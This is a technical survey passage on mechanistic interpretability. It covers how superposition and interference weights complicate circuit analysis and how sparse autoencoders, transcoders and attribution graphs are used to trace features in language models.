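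They therefore trained a neural network to predict, from the whole graph, which edges belong to a circuit, using small transformers built to contain known circuits. They measured the probability that the network ranked a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The median on 16 unseen cases was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when the network could not pass information between edges. Nobody has yet tried the method on an ordinary language model, and Tan and colleagues point out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for such a model to compare against.

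## Estimating how much superposition disturbs a circuit

A circuit search finds which links between components matter for a behaviour. Identifying what passes along those links gets harder as more features share the residual stream and interfere more with each other.

### Counting neurons and features

GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction, and the stream has only 768 dimensions, so these directions must overlap. The Welch bound gives the least possible overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For these neurons, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0357. Random directions would give 1/√768, or 0.0361, so training can barely reduce the average overlap below chance, though it can change which neurons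 overlap.

This doesn't prove that the model has more features than dimensions, because computing one feature can take many neurons. For example, a network can approximate the square of a quantity with 50 ReLU neurons, each adding a bend at a different point, and all 50 write along the same direction. Neurons in different layers can also write the same feature. In principle, all 36,864 write directions could be combinations of 768 orthogonal feature directions, and no feature would interfere with any other.

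A better argument, from Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), starts from what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, had found 13 million features in a Claude model. These included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah concluded that there were probably at least a hundred times more features to find. His argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each thing it represents. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining features for its street and type of business, the model needs far fewer features.

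Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a count that gives rare features less weight. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and compute

F = exp(−(the sum, over features i, of pᵢ log pᵢ))

F is 10 when ten features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all of it. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this ratio peaked at about 20 in an early MLP layer. But the result depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary got larger, because the autoencoder split single features into finer ones. The measure is more reliable for comparing networks than for counting the features in a single network.

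### The size of the noise

Suppose feature directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k features are active at strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature is the sum of k such cosines, so its standard deviation is √(k/d). With d = 1,024 and k = 64, the standard deviation is 0.25.

Suppose later neurons treat a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between the correct values of 0 and 1. This threshold is two standard deviations above zero, and normally distributed noise would exceed it about 2.3% of the time. About 230 of 10,000 inactive features would therefore seem active. One or two of the 64 active features would fall below the threshold, so nearly four in five detections would be false.

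| Active features | Standard deviation of an inactive reading | False detections among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 0.177 | 23 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 230 |
| 128 | 0.354 | 790 |

The error in reading one feature depends on how many features are active, while the total number of features affects only how many false detections are possible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accordingly describes superposition as a regime with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

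Real features differ in strength. Because the variances of their interference terms add, one feature at strength 8 causes as much noise as 64 features at strength 1. Related features also tend to be active together, so the overlaps that matter are those between features that occur in the same text. An analyst who has candidate directions can add up the interference terms for a feature on real prompts and compare the total with the feature's usual strength. An average cosine close to 1/√d between feature directions is almost unavoidable, so it is a poor guide to the errors.

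### Learned arrangements and negative biases

Rearranging the directions can't help much if any feature is equally likely to occur with any other. In the example with 64 active and 10,000 inactive features, the Welch bound implies that even the best arrangement lowers the standard deviation only from 0.25 to about 0.24. Training can help more by giving the smallest overlaps to features that often occur together, and by using nonlinear functions to remove noise.

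In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied both effects in small networks that compress n features into m dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, or with features that were always active, the network kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store extra features in superposition, starting with the less important ones.

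To explain this, they split the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

When S is close to 1, inputs with one active feature or none dominate the sum. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, as in the triangle example. A negative bias b removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero. It also lowers the correct readings, and the networks compensated by lengthening the feature vectors. In the noise estimate, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the false detections from 230 to about 14, but the neurons would miss about 10 of the 64 active features.

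To describe the arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (the sum, over all features j, of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²)

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle of three features, D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Correlations changed the arrangement. When six features formed two groups that tended to be active together, a typical network placed each feature opposite one from the other group, so that the strongest interference fell on features that seldom coincided. The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model.

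### Computing with shared neurons

A circuit has to compute with features as well as store them. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which normally takes two neurons per feature because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They trained a layer of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were rare enough, the layer computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

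*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a pattern in which neurons share the work of computing the absolute values of several features. For example, a neuron might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a wrong 4 to B's. A second neuron corrects this error by pushing B's output below zero, where the final ReLU sets it to zero, so the two neurons have to be interpreted together.

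In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far logical ANDs can share neurons. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m features, each of which is 0 or 1. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so using a separate neuron for each pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Their design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active.

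A single such neuron is ambiguous because it fires for any pair of features in its subset. To read "A and B", a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If A and B are active, all of these neurons fire. If C and D are active instead, only the few that also contain C and D fire, so the average stays near zero. For a fixed limit on the number of active features, a single layer needs only about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition.

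Errors would grow over many layers, so for deep circuits Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers, which take a slightly wrong encoding of the features and return one with less interference. This raises the required width to about m^(2/3). If real models correct errors like this, a small disturbance to an activation should fade in later layers. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small had found plateaus, regions around an activation vector where the output barely changes. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that point to error correction for specific features in large language models. Plateaus would also make gradient-based attribution unreliable, since a gradient only measures the effect of very small changes.

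They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. A linear probe, which is a readout trained on a network's activations, can therefore find "A and B" in a network that never uses it. Analysts looking for an algorithm's variables need an intervention to show that the network uses the value.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also proves a limit on sharing, using a counting argument. If one architecture can perform any task in a family given the right weights, the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish the tasks. For m′ outputs that are each the AND of two inputs, this takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons with n² weights, each holding a fixed number of bits, can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n such outputs. For n = 3,072, n²/log₂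 n is about 800,000, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can store, without computing on them, may grow exponentially with n.

The paper's construction comes close to this limit without errors. In its simplest case, it keeps the noise in each neuron below ¼ and then uses a few ReLU steps to round the values to 0 or 1. But it assumes that features are either on or off and that very few are on at once. The number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active features, so it does not explain how a model could compute with 64 active features of varying strength.

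Trained networks may also learn quite different solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron connected to every input, rather than to a sparse random subset, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups by their weights on those two inputs. The table gives each group's output when the bias is 0.05 and the other inputs are inactive.

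| Weights on the two inputs | Neither active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (first row − second − third + fourth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs, so a circuit diagram with neurons as nodes would contain every possible edge, even though the method fits in a small table.

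### The compressed-computation dispute

A simpler test is whether 50 neurons can compute 100 separate ReLUs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to do this. It has 100 inputs, which are rarely active and take values between −1 and 1. Each input x enters a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along a fixed random direction. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output to it, and the network should return ReLU(x) + x for each input.

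Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833, which is higher than the trained network's error.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traces the gain, which had looked like computation in superposition, to interference in the residual stream. The design relied on the stream to carry x through unchanged, but the random directions overlap slightly, so each input came back with small amounts of the others mixed in. The MLP layer was therefore learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects for the overlaps. The layer could lower the loss by learning part of this correction, without computing any extra ReLUs. The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared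 when the researchers set M to zero, and it grew with the size of M up to a point. When they continued training a network without the M it had been trained with, its loss immediately returned to 0.0833.

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported a version that does seem to compute in superposition (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*). They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still learned only half the ReLUs. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half of them. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, so spreading the error over all the outputs lowers the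 loss. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution.

The mechanism resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each input strongly activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, so it approximately undoes the encoding. As a test, the researchers transferred the neuron values produced by one input to the neurons in another input's codeword. The second input's output was the largest in every case, so the set of strongly active neurons identifies the input.

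Because the codewords overlap, an active input also leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. The network reduces this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 0.81 of their correct values. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same compromise for stored features, where suppressing interference also shrinks the true values. Weights computed from the codewords and just three numbers give a loss within 13% of the trained network's, although the variation among individual weights is only partly understood.

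Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but the loss determined whether it appeared when the network and inputs were the same. Neither experiment used cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on.

### Algorithmic tasks that resist superposition

Sparsity also matters. In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues published a study of small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, and others from ordinary training. The entropy measure gave about 12 effective features for reversal and about 10 for sorting.

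The researchers then compressed the residual stream into fewer and fewer dimensions, starting from 45 for reversal. Once there were only as many dimensions as effective features, further compression reduced the number of features without producing superposition, and performance eventually collapsed. This is probably because these tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so interference would be constant instead of rare.

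Researchers often test circuit methods on compiled or algorithmic models because they know which algorithm these models implement. If these models contain little superposition, recovering that algorithm is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model.

### Interference weights

Suppose an analyst has found the right features and wants to map the links between them. The virtual weight from one feature to another depends on the dot product of the first feature's write direction and the second's read direction. This product is rarely zero when many features share the stream. If there were 10,000 features on each side, with random directions in 1,024 dimensions, around 50 of the 100 million pairs would have cosines beyond ±0.156 by chance, five times the typical size. Sorting the links by strength would move these accidental links towards the top.

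In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) count a weight as interference, under one of their definitions, if removing it doesn't increase the loss. When they trained two copies of a toy model from different random starting points, the real weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The problem is smaller for a single prompt. If 64 features are active on each side, only 4,096 of the 100 million weights can have any effect. Olah and his co-authors say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which trace the links between features active on one prompt.

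A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson identified such weights in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. They then wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. In the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

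They scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is

½ × (the average, over the data, of Varₚ(a))

where a lists the weight's contributions to the logits and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities p. This estimates how far removing the weight would shift the model's predictions. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, and so does raising a token that other paths have already ruled out. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights.

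Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights by size worked far worse. Size isn't always misleading, though, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text connected it to parts of Chinese characters and were helpful. Removing weights by effectiveness also doesn't eliminate all interference, because helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range.

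The pruned description is still long. About half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million links for a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect better units would help more than better scores.

A large weight can also mislead when another path cancels its effect. One feature in this model is active on newlines in code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from token positions. The path through attention carries almost the opposite position signal, so together the two paths add a roughly constant amount to the feature's input. In a diagram of the direct path alone, the feature would appear to depend on position. Before drawing a link, an analyst should check that the features it connects are active together, add up any parallel paths, and measure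 how removing the link changes the output.

### Shared neurons and attention superposition

Superposition also makes the nodes of a circuit diagram ambiguous. In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, ablating one neuron removes only part of each of 10 to 12 codewords. The ablation would have a small effect on many functions, even though the neuron is an ordinary part of each. Two circuits can also share neurons without passing information to each other, so an overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share a step.

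Heads have a corresponding problem, attention superposition, in which several heads together carry out one attention-based operation. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer, attention-only model with two heads that solves its task perfectly. What the model should copy from a token depends on other tokens that the head reading that token doesn't attend to, so the two heads learn outputs that interfere usefully with each other.

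For example, suppose one head writes X + Y and another in the same layer writes Z − Y. The stream receives X + Z, but direct logit attribution credits the first head with Y and the second with −Y. Attribution looks similar when later heads erase an earlier head's output, but here neither head can be responding to the other, because heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs. Contributions from the same layer that cancel on nearly every prompt suggest that the analyst should treat the heads as one unit. It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Turner and colleagues thought the four heads of their small model were probably polysemantic, but did not split them.

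### Approximate variables and unusual inputs

Even with suitable units, a variable in an algorithm-level model usually matches the network only approximately. Hänni and colleagues make this precise. A feature f is linearly represented with interference ε if some readout vector r satisfies

|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every allowed input x, where a(x) is the activation vector. If ε is small, two neurons can read two such features, and a later readout can recover their AND. A weaker condition is that a flat boundary separates the inputs with f = 1 from those with f = 0. This isn't enough, because the gap between the two groups may be tiny, and there are cases where no MLP layer can make the AND of two such features separable. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate for a variable that the next layer can't use. Analysts should report how widely the readings vary compared with the gap, in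 addition to the probe's accuracy.

These definitions allow only inputs with few active features. In the noise estimate, doubling the number of active features from 64 to 128 more than triples the false detections, from 230 to 790. A prompt that combines many unrelated topics might have a similar effect. An algorithm that passes every test on short prompts from one template could then fail on longer text, even though the circuit diagram would be the same. Testing it on prompts with more active features would reveal such failures.

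Attacks can also exploit interference by making small changes to many overlapping features, so that the changes add up when one feature is read. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. If superposition were generally the main cause of this vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. The training cut the number of effective features by up to 60% on harder tasks, but raised it to as much as double on simple tasks with enough capacity. A failure under attack therefore isn't enough to show that interference caused it.

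## Splitting the stream into learned features and tracing links between them

Heads and neurons make ambiguous nodes for a circuit, so much recent work trains a separate network to split activations into features and uses those features as the nodes instead. The simplest such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

For an activation vector x, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give the standard form of an SAE:

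f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder W_E computes a strength for each feature, and the columns of the decoder W_D form a dictionary of the features' directions. The first term of the loss keeps x̂ close to x, so that the features preserve the information in the vector. With more features than dimensions, countless dictionaries could do this equally well. The second term, λ times the sum of the strengths, penalises every active feature and so favours dictionaries that can describe a typical vector with few features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

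The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If a single feature with a unit direction is active at strength 1, minimising (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a strength and doubling the length of its decoder column, so the columns' lengths have to be fixed or included in the penalty. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

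An SAE takes one linear reading per feature instead of searching for the best decomposition of each vector, so interference affects it too. In the earlier triangle example, with A at 1 and B at 0.4, an encoder that reads along the feature directions gives 0.8 for A and misses B. Changing the reading directions doesn't solve the problem. To recover B exactly alongside either A or C, B's reading direction would need a dot product of 1 with B's feature direction and 0 with the other two. But the three feature directions sum to zero, so their dot products with any reading direction must also sum to zero. Whatever the SAE misses remains in the error, x − x̂.

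### From representation to computation

SAEs placed before and after an MLP layer show which features are present at each point, but not how the layer computed the later ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one prompt, helps activate a feature after the layer. Patching can show that this happens on that prompt, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature would have it in other sentences. The link runs through many neurons, and its strength depends on which of them are active.

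A transcoder avoids the neurons by learning to imitate the whole layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the SAE's form with a different target, the layer's output instead of its input. If feature i has decoder direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has encoder direction eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

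Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product, a virtual weight between features, is the same for every input. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret one first-layer feature from the weights alone. The tokens with the largest direct effect on it included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames. In a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, so the change of target did not visibly reduce interpretability.

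With one transcoder per layer, the same information can appear as a new feature in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that in many models the norm of the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by that norm, so old information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. Crosscoders address the repetition by learning one dictionary for several layers, so a single feature can stand for the same information in all of them. But a crosscoder that reads all those layers together doesn't show which layer computed the feature.

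A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) keeps that order. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = the sum, over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error in every layer's MLP output plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature, where dᵢ now concatenates all the feature's decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off, a strong activation is penalised only slightly more than a moderate one, which limits the shrinkage.

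On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed these into features in layer 1. The resulting diagram is simpler, but if the original model passes the information through seven steps, the diagram omits them.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to draw attribution graphs, each describing how the model arrived at one output on one prompt. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

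Replacing every MLP output with the output of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers chose prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Errors accumulate in the replacement model because each layer's mistakes change the input to the next.

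This figure depends heavily on the text. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% for GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders, but on prompts from the memory tasks it studies. A high match on one narrow task is little evidence of how the replacement would do on ordinary text.

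The analyst runs the original model on the chosen prompt and records the difference between the true MLP output and the cross-layer transcoder's version at each layer and position. The analyst then adds each difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an unexplained error node.

The analyst also fixes all attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. The error nodes would make the match exact for any dictionary, even a random one, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

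**Computing the edges.** The nodes are token embeddings, active features, errors and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, every direct link is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × (the sum, over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t, of d_sℓ · J_ℓ e_t)

where d_sℓ is the decoder vector of s for layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and J_ℓ carries t's reading direction back through the residual connections and frozen attention heads to layer ℓ. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU. One backward pass per target gives all of its incoming edges.

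**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives 2 from an input token and 2 from an error node, and Q receives 1 from the input token. If we take absolute values and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, P's influence on the output is 0.75 and Q's is 0.25. The input token's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is the remaining 0.375. The share that comes from input tokens, here 0.625, is called the replacement score.

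By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the influence calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other both remain, so an analyst has to check the signs.

### One prompt from start to finish

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues traced this output back to the words.

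Three features are active at "Digital", each responding to the word in a different context or capitalisation, but only its first letter matters here. Attention heads carry this information to the last position, where it activates features that promote tokens starting with D, which researchers label "say D_". In the same way, "Analytics" activates a feature for A as the second letter, and "Group" contributes the G. Features labelled "say DA_" combine the first two letters. All of these feed "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". The three words also affect the output directly through attention heads, without passing through another MLP feature. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

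"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in turn in the original model, with attention still frozen. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the matching first-letter features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered "say DA_", as the graph predicts. The single "say _A" feature had little effect on the output at this strength, and the researchers had to multiply its activation by −5 to see an effect.

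Part of this agreement is expected from how edges are calculated. Each edge is computed from the decoder of one feature and the encoder of the next, so changing the first will nearly always change the second as predicted. Only the later effects, such as the fall in "DAG" itself, really test the graph. For each group, the researchers also used the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which favours a positive result.

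They therefore ran a broader test on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and comparing the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancy grew quickly over further layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

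In a 2025 joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of its findings. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph of Gemma-2-2B links "Dallas" to "Texas" features and then to "say Austin" features, but it also has direct links from Dallas to Austin. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, researchers used the method to find features that mark where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued the ambiguous phrase "Because the suspect changed the file".

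*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. Its graphs agreed with ablations in the original model about as well as in the 2025 language-model test, but the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, not a random sample.

### Why attention goes where it does

A graph traced with frozen attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, which is part of many algorithms. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph from Ameisen and colleagues shows "Sally" features raising the logit of "Sally". It omits the more interesting step, in which a head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it is "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but not to whatever made that option correct. The researchers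 found many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

The missing step can be written in terms of features. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

score = the sum, over features p at the query position and q at the key position, of f_p f_q (d_pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_q)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Ge and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM". At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most joined a "Web" feature at the current position to a feature at "M" for being preceded by "Web". When they traced the second feature back, they reached a head in layer 2 that attends to the previous token. This recovers both steps of the induction algorithm.

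The number of feature pairs quickly becomes a problem. With 100 active features at each position, a head's attention score between two positions has 10,000 terms. Heads may also be the wrong units if several of them carry out one operation together.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers. Lorsa has many sparsely active heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Groups of heads share their query and key weights, because performance dropped when each head had only a few query and key dimensions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that draws graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder features and Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the pairs of features that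 most affect where the head attends.

But Lorsa's query and key weights differ from the original model's, so a reason for attending shown in such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. It has to be tested by changing the query or key features in that model.

### Circuits that cover more than one prompt

An attribution graph describes a transformer's computation on one input, while an algorithm-level model usually covers a whole class of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but they don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Several other methods use different nodes and links and differ in scope.

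| Method | Nodes | Links | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Transcoder features and errors | Exact sums with attention frozen | One prompt |
| Sparse feature circuit | SAE features and errors | Gradient estimates | Usually a set of prompts |
| Global weights | Transcoder features | Virtual weights, often adjusted for how features co-occur | All inputs |
| Residual replacement model | SAE features, averaged over an image | Gradient estimates between adjacent layers | One image |

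Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which use SAE features from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They estimate each feature's effect by attribution patching and average it over many prompts. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, these circuits differ from Anthropic's graphs mainly in how the features are learned, since both include error nodes. Because the effects are averaged, a sparse feature circuit describes a task. But as Dunefsky and colleagues note, an average no longer shows how much a link matters on any particular input.

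Transcoders offer another route, because their virtual weights hold on every input. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these weights directly and ran into interference. The largest weights of a "say a game name" feature mostly led to features with no clear connection to games. Even among the top millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. The researchers therefore adjusted the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j:

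adjusted weight = Vᵢⱼ × (the average of aᵢaⱼ) / (the average of aⱼ)

This adjustment removed many of the unrelated links. But it also ranked some extremely small weights highly, just because their features often occur together. If one feature always keeps another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the inhibition.

Restricting the analysis to addition worked better. The researchers took all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining links made sense. Features for the individual numbers fed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which in turn fed features for sums ending in 5. The resulting description covers many inputs, but only for addition, and it omits links through attention.

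Goodfire's replication shows that selecting features on a single prompt can pick out special cases. It used the same kind of task as the ACDC test, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire picked the most influential CLT features on this prompt, then measured their effects for every two-digit starting year. The feature with the largest effect on "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell whether the special cases come from GPT-2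 or from its CLT.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two tools for interpreting learned features. WeightLens infers a feature's meaning from the weights, and CircuitLens adds information about which inputs activate the feature and what it then affects.

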